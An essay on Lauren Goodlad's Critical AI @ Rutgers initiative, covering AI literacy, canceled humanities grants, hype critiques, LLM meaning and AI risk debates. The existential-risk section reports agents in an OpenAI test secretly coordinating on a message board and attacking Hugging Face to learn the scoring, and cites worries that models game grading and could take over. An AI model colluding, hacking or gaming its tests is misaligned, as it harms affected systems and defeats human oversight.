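By 2026 Goodlad was worried about other AI literacy programs. Duke University's Franklin Humanities Institute (2026) announced her September 23 talk, "Teaching Critical AI Literacies". The announcement criticizes universities for promoting "vaguely defined standards" of AI literacy and competency with little or no faculty consultation. She proposes that students and faculty learn about chatbots "as researchers, not as users or consumers", and that decisions begin with the goals of particular courses. Much of the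 complaint is about who gets to decide, so it fits that a state branch of the American Association of University Professors helped organize the event.

### Design Justice Labs and the canceled grant

UCHRI describes Design Justice Labs as a public collaboration that peer-reviews and publishes student-led research and resources for teachers. Rutgers honored its first Design Justice Lab Fellows in May 2025, when students and others from across the campus showed their projects at the initiative's DiscoTECH. A new chancellor's office program supported them.

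A month earlier, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had canceled one of Goodlad's NEH grants. UCHRI doesn't name the grant, but the Institute for the Study of Global Racial Justice lists two, one for "Unboxing AI" and one for Design Justice Labs. The canceled grant was probably the one for Design Justice Labs, since the work on "Unboxing AI" was due to finish in August 2022. Neither profile gives the amount. The grant was meant to fund a shared digital infrastructure for teaching and research on generative AI, centered on students and communities. The project survived, but it is unclear how much of that infrastructure the team could still build.

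Other universities also lost grants. Michigan Public (2025) reported that more than a thousand NEH grants ended that month, including $491,863 for a University of Richmond center on AI and the liberal arts that was to serve 15 colleges. The NSF also canceled a grant for AI literacy research by Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder. She told Miller and Zimmer (2025), of the *New York Times*, that it was the one she had thought "totally safe".

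In March 2026 the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) published court exhibits showing how DOGE had chosen the NEH grants. Justin Fox, a member of the DOGE team, gave ChatGPT descriptions of 1,162 grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He wanted a yes or no and an explanation, all in under 120 characters. The guide had warned students about "entrusting high-stakes tasks to probabilistic statistical models", and Fox's use of ChatGPT is a clear example.

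The council had sued along with the American Historical Association and the Modern Language Association, and that spring Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them. According to CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"*, she found that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She barred the administration from enforcing the terminations. Rutgers was not among the three groups, and it is uncertain whether the ruling restores its grant.

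### Contesting AI, refusing it or learning to use it

A university could teach every student the five literacies and still sign a contract for campus-wide chatbots. In *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026), Shreya Chowdhary, Justine Zhang and Ben Green of the University of Michigan argue that hype does its damage by helping the industry to gather power and money, spread AI through every sector and leave the public with little say. A claim can do all that whether or not it is true, so correcting it leaves the damage in place. They think critics have misunderstood the problem, because most treat hype as a set of false claims and prescribe better knowledge. They conclude that the right response is "not literacy, but contestation", by which they mean undermining the promoters' legitimacy and organizing people to pursue other futures for AI.

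The Rutgers guide already accepts much of this. It tells instructors that "no teacher or student can neutralize AI's pervasive harms", because the harms come from an industry with concentrated power. It also describes as "flawed thinking" the assumption that teachers' main job is now to teach responsible use of whatever the companies supply. The guide aims to restore the ability to decide whether and how to use a chatbot "from positions of knowledge, citizenship, and care". That ability helps a student whose instructor allows a choice, but is much less help to one whose university has built the chatbot into the software she uses to submit her homework.

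The initiative can reasonably reply that people need to know about a technology to contest it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) finds that institutions often respond to challenges first by denying harm or obscuring who is responsible, so challengers have to document systematically what a system does and who built it. Students practice this when they audit a chatbot for bias. But the paper also warns that a dispute confined to technical questions can end up being fought on the institution's terms, and that institutions that lose a dispute often delay the resulting changes or carry them out only in part. Challengers therefore also need organization, both to win the dispute and to make sure the changes are carried out.

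I find no real conflict between the two aims.

 

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) combines them, proposing better technical literacy together with regulation, accountability for institutions and democratic input. Its case for literacy even starts from a premise close to that of Chowdhary and colleagues, that technology companies profit from public confusion and fear about AI. If so, reducing that confusion would work against the companies' interests.

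Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, also calls her work critical AI literacy, but she and her colleagues want universities to resist adopting the technology. On her web page *Critical AI*, she and her co-authors define the term as the knowledge needed for "an expert-level critical perspective", enough to tell hype from real claims in theoretical computer science. They also want universities to take back control of their own technological infrastructure and protect students and staff from losing skills.

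The best case for refusal is that a student who has a machine write her essay misses the practice the essay was supposed to give her, and that a university that rents its tools from a few companies becomes dependent on them. If adoption isn't inevitable, as the Radboud group insists, then teaching people to adapt concedes too much at the start. The group weakens its case by adding that AI cannot produce real academic work, which is no longer true now that AI systems prove theorems that had been open for decades. The worry about lost skills doesn't depend on that claim, though, because a more capable chatbot gives a student more reason to skip the practice.

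Critical AI @ Rutgers stops short of refusing chatbots altogether. Its guide respects students who opt out, but also describes courses in which students use chatbots. Goodlad and Matthew Stone's NSF planning grant goes further toward accepting classroom use. Research with Rutgers lists among its intended results "models for the equitable and sustainable trajectory of the technology in the college classroom", which assumes that the technology will be in the classroom. Someone at Radboud could fairly object that a student who audits a chatbot still has to open an account and hand over data, so the distinction between researcher and user is less clear than Goodlad suggests.

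Other critics of the initiative want students to learn to use AI well. They argue that employers increasingly expect this skill, that a student who learns nothing about it in class will fall behind one who picks it up at home, and that practice teaches people where a tool fails. Goodlad, Stoerger and their co-authors reply that a good prompt takes knowledge and control of writing, which students acquire by writing. They doubt that employers will prefer someone who depends on a chatbot to someone who has probed its limits, and mention a report of companies receiving hundreds of identical cover letters. Their point about writing is persuasive, but the one about employers is harder to make now that chatbots can finish long programming tasks than it was when they mostly produced mediocre drafts. A graduate could also reasonably want both kinds of training.

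*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) suggests teaching students to evaluate claims about AI as well as AI output, an addition that would suit the Rutgers approach. It points out that a practitioner with real experience may speak in the same escalating, urgent way as a salesman, so students can't identify hype by its tone or by assuming bad faith, and would have to check the claim itself. Critics' claims need checking too, and the guide's sentence about "no evidence" for productivity gains would make a good first assignment.

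The paper offers a framework but no measurements. The guide gives reasons to expect its methods to work but reports no trial of them. A useful trial would compare students who had audited a chatbot with students who had only received a course policy, and follow both groups for at least a semester. It would need to record how often students had a chatbot do their writing, since a student can know all six harms and still use one late at night before a deadline.

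## Its view of AI compared with those of other centres and critics

The AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) are better known than Critical AI @ Rutgers. All three study the power of technology companies and the people AI harms, but for different audiences. Duke University Press describes the Rutgers journal as a space for research, teaching ideas and "public humanities", and its readers are probably mostly scholars, teachers and students. AI Now, which began at New York University in 2017 and is now independent, writes mainly for legislators and regulators.

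The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded DAIR in December 2021, and two years later it had 16 people on three continents. Some of its work is closer to labor organizing than anything at Rutgers. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 15 data workers from four continents investigated questions they chose themselves, and participants later testified before the European Parliament. DAIR also runs an interactive map of surveillance companies and a podcast about AI hype that passed 100,000 downloads in 2024. Rutgers can't match this contact with workers and lawmakers, but its strengths are a peer-reviewed journal and regular access to classrooms.

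The three groups also share people. Duke lists Meredith Whittaker, AI Now's co-founder, and Deborah Raji among the journal's editors, with AI Now as their affiliation. Whittaker's affiliation is out of date, as she has been president of the Signal Foundation since 2022. Milagros Miceli, who leads the Data Workers' Inquiry, is on the advisory board. Because of this overlap, agreement among the three groups is weaker confirmation than agreement among independent groups would be.

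Raley and Rhee drew the field more broadly than any of these groups. Their five lines of inquiry were history, the idea of the human, how AI systems classify and produce knowledge, rhetoric and art, and how to interpret a system whose decisions even its makers can't explain. Some of their best examples are artists, such as Anna Ridler, who photographed thousands of tulips over three months, labeled the pictures by hand and trained an image generator on them so that viewers could see whose judgments it had learned from. Raley and Rhee find the term "AI" reductive and even absurd, but they tolerate it because it covers a whole arrangement of machines, practices and beliefs. Goodlad usually puts the term in quotation marks.

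Goodlad differs more seriously with Raley and Rhee over how fast critics should revise their ideas. Raley and Rhee wrote that the field's concepts "must remain unsettled" because the technology keeps changing. In the August 2026 interview with University of California Press, Goodlad said she would stand behind nearly every sentence in the journal's 2024 special issue on chatbots.

Offert and Dhaliwal (2024), who both contributed to Raley and Rhee's special issue, argue that scholars in critical AI studies read too much into single outputs, rely on theories made for older kinds of computing, and are preoccupied with tracing each harm to a cause. The first criticism could apply to Goodlad and Stoerger's teaching guide, which cites a Google search summary from May 2024 that incorrectly called Barack Obama the first Muslim president. One bad answer doesn't show how often such systems are wrong,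 but the guide also cites tests with hundreds of responses.

### Signifiers and signs

Goodlad's view of LLMs depends on the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's theory of language. Saussure described a sign as a signifier, the form of a word, joined to a signified, the concept that goes with it. The letters t-r-e-e are a signifier, and a reader of English supplies the concept. Goodlad said in the interview that LLMs train on signifiers and not on signs, and so don't understand language "the way the person reading this interview does".

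Saussure also separated *langue*, the system of a language, from *parole*, what people do when they speak or write it. In *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language*, Goodlad argues that literary critics learned to concentrate on the system and the finished text and neglected the act of writing, and she wants them to return to it. She borrows the psycholinguist Herbert Clark's view that using language means acting so that other people recognize what you mean. She also takes the French expression *vouloir-dire* ("to mean", literally "to want to say") from the philosopher Jacques Derrida.

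Her main example is Winston Smith in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, who risks being killed by his government or sent to a labor camp for 25 years when he starts a diary, and then can't remember what he intended to write. She compares this with opening Word in August 2025 and finding that Microsoft had built its Copilot chatbot into the program without her consent. Her own worry is that Microsoft wants to turn writers into users.

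Goodlad thinks an LLM is neither *langue* nor *parole* but closer to the linguist Zellig Harris's idea that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar surroundings. "Doctor" and "nurse" both appear near "hospital", and "trout" seldom does, so a program can learn a lot about words by counting their neighbors. Goodlad builds on Alvarado's essay *What Large Language Models Know*, which blames this design for chatbots' false statements because it bases meaning on how words relate to each other and leaves out what they refer to.

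Goodlad also draws on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper argued that ever-larger models require a great deal of energy and money, that text scraped from the internet overrepresents the views of people who already dominate it, and that datasets had become too big for anyone to document. These arguments, which take up much of the paper, are not about understanding.

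"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the image of a parrot to explain why fluent output is risky. According to the paper, a model strings together word forms based on how they combined in its training data, without reference to meaning. Readers imagine somebody who meant the words, as they do with any text, so they may trust a false or bigoted sentence because it reads well. Gebru and Mitchell worked at Google, where managers wanted the paper withdrawn or the employees' names removed. Gebru's employment there had ended by December 2020, a year before she started DAIR.

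Bender and Alexander Koller had made the underlying argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one islander. It handles small talk well, but then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks for help making a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it can't give any useful advice.

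### What a model can learn from word forms

Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller's defenders can reply that people have written a lot about bears, but it is harder to answer experiments on a model's internal workings that way.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it the board. It learned to name legal moves almost every time. It still did so when they withheld every training game that began with one of the four possible openings, so memorizing games can't explain the result. They then trained a second program to read the board position from the model's internal numbers, and it was usually right. When they changed those numbers as if a disc had been flipped, the model's predictions changed to fit the new position.

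Using only signifiers, the model had built something that worked like a board. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that much of human meaning also consists of relations between concepts. Someone who understands the word "mortgage", for example, knows how it connects to loans, houses and missed payments, even though there is no object to point at. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, a model that has learned those connections has learned part of the meaning.

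Leif Weatherby, a literary theorist in Goodlad's own discipline, disagrees with the parrot view. In *Language Machines* (2025), he attacks "remainder humanism", the habit of defining the human as whatever machines can't yet do. *Drop #51. Poetics is All You Need*, a newsletter essay on the book by reincantamentox, describes the dominant response among theorists as "deflationary", meaning that they insist whatever LLMs produce is not really language.

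Othello is a tiny world, and the list of moves completely determines the position on the board. No collection of text determines the real world so well, and a model could learn everything people write about toothache without knowing what one feels like. But the experiment shows that a model trained only on signifiers doesn't necessarily learn only signifiers. The premise that models train only on signifiers is also weaker than it used to be, since training data now include images, as Goodlad and Stoerger note in their guide, and developers also train models on whether their code runs.

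Goodlad also cites as evidence the huge workforce that labels data and rates answers. She says models need these workers because models don't understand language. But a medical student who understands every word of her textbook still needs someone to correct her diagnoses, so the need for correction doesn't settle whether models understand language.

The idea of wanting to say something holds up better. Piantadosi and Hill could probably accept Goodlad's careful statement that models don't understand language as her reader does. A student who writes an essay is trying to tell somebody something, and a generated essay isn't her attempt to do so, however good it is. Teachers therefore have a reason to assign essays that doesn't depend on chatbots writing them badly.

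### Fast models and slow effects

In the interview, Goodlad said that some of the most powerful companies in history "are doing their best to create the perception" that AI is evolving very quickly. She called GPT-5 one of OpenAI's least impressive launches and said that companies mythologize version numbers to make progress look unstoppable. She has a point about version numbers, but if they are mostly marketing, a disappointing launch like GPT-5 is poor evidence about the pace of research.

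METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a more direct measure. It estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the length doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, so the figure doesn't transfer to teaching or nursing.

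Mathematical results are even harder to dismiss as marketing. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas look almost the same, but mathematicians have long known a quick way to calculate the determinant, and the proofs show that no comparably quick way exists for the permanent using additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step.

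Goodlad gave her interview three months before these proofs. Companies do exaggerate, but "perception" is the wrong word for the rapid progress, which is real.

Her doubts about workplaces have better support. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that no model met the standard it expects of employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Bender warned about this kind of gap between tests and useful work in her 2022 talk.

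Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check it and find people who want it. A 30% increase is large for an office tool, but it would disappoint a manager who expected output to rise as much as coding activity.

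Goodlad made the stronger claim that running the models often costs considerably more than employing the workers they are supposed to replace, and that the models can rarely replace those workers on any budget. She gave no figures, and costs vary so much from task to task that the claim is hard to test as stated. Slow economic effects also don't show that the models have stopped improving.

### Existential risk

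Goodlad's recent work contains little about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and she doesn't mention it in the August interview. In *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language*, she refers to "supposedly human-level" AGI and calls scaling laws pseudo-scientific. These formulas predict how much a model's errors will fall as developers add data and computing power. In their guide, she and Stoerger call AGI a poorly defined concept, often used for marketing and tied to the history of eugenics, and focus on "actually existing harms".

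The guide also quotes the law professor Lawrence Lessig in support of SB 1047, a California bill he considered "modest". The bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes such as mass-casualty attacks. The guide cites it as an example of corporate lobbying, so the reference is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe. In 2023 the initiative's homepage, as quoted by NJ ACTS, described AI as subject to "hype, misinformation, and anxiety".

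In "Intromaxxing", her introduction to the journal's October 2026 issue, Goodlad discusses the Hugging Face break-in, but the journal's announcement doesn't give her opinion of it. Her known statements show that she distrusts the idea of AGI, but she could still worry a great deal about what existing systems could do.

The break-in happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that can take actions on a computer. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous system designing and carrying out such an attack, and complained that few people seemed ready to face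 the implications. The article disclosed that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic.

People at DAIR have been much more explicit than Goodlad. In 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning about extinction. A DAIR engineer called the warning "self-serving hype" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. That same year, the "Stochastic Parrots" authors answered an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted attention on exploitative companies, not on "imaginary 'powerful digital minds'", according to ACS's *A strange ideology is behind the AI pause*.

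In 2021 Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) applied it to warnings of extinction. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI might kill everyone, and Evan Hubinger, who still works there, had put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Seymour accepts that both men are sincere, but objects that a machine powerful enough to end humanity also sounds worth an enormous investment, and that people who fear it can justify building it by saying that somebody worse would do so otherwise. Bareis and Ackerl add that stories about catastrophic AI already influence policy decisions.

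Seymour also thinks the case for this danger rests on a confusion. He sees an LLM as a fixed function with no more goals of its own than a thermostat. In his view, researchers say it has goals because this helps them predict its output, then start treating those goals as real causes that could lead it to resist being switched off. But a system can do harm without having goals of its own. A thermostat turns on the furnace without any inner life, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened whether or not OpenAI's agents really wanted anything.

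His point about money is better, though it only gives readers a reason to check the warnings. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) replies that the boy who cried wolf lived among real wolves. He cites people with no AI product to sell, including Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, and argues that AI could be far more dangerous than the critics admit even if extinction is unlikely. Bailey's warning is about banks, so it supports Phillips's moderate claim but not Hubinger's 10% figure.

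Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, makes the more alarming case. He told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Gaming a test is far short of taking over, and the three-year forecast is one expert's judgment, but METR's account of the break-in closely fits his concern about gaming.

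The Rutgers guide starts from a related problem. It describes LLMs as "misaligned" for reliable human use and credits OpenAI's researchers with making this clear. This probably refers to OpenAI's 2022 report on training with human feedback, which Christiano co-wrote.

In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport blames the laboratories but does not accept their forecasts. He thinks that ordinary research safety and a focus on useful products would prevent most of the public's fear, and that the companies are too committed to superintelligence to change course themselves. In his view, a government could have good reason to intervene even if Christiano is wrong about AI takeover.

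### Who benefits

In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer share Chowdhary, Zhang and Green's objection to the attention critics give to hype. They argue that the people using a tool often don't care whether it does what its seller promises. The US State Department, for example, has used AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech it dislikes. If the software flags the wrong people, officials still get more deportations, and other foreigners become afraid to speak.

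They make a similar argument about wages. IKEA took much of the furniture market without matching a cabinetmaker's quality, and an employer can offer a paralegal less even if a chatbot can't match the paralegal's work. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe the industry's claims about replacing workers as advertising. Blix and Glimmer agree, but point out that the advertising is meant for investors and corporate customers, while for workers the same claims are a threat.

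Blix and Glimmer don't entirely follow their own advice. They say that models are by design unable to tell truth from bullshit, which is a claim about what the technology can't do. Such a general claim is hard to maintain when models write proofs that pass a checker. Blix and Glimmer's argument about wages doesn't need it, because better models would put more pressure on workers.

Much of this objection does not apply to Goodlad, who often writes about who profits from AI. It does apply to her claim that models can rarely replace human workers. Even if that claim is true, a copywriter may lose her job because her manager believes a model can replace her.
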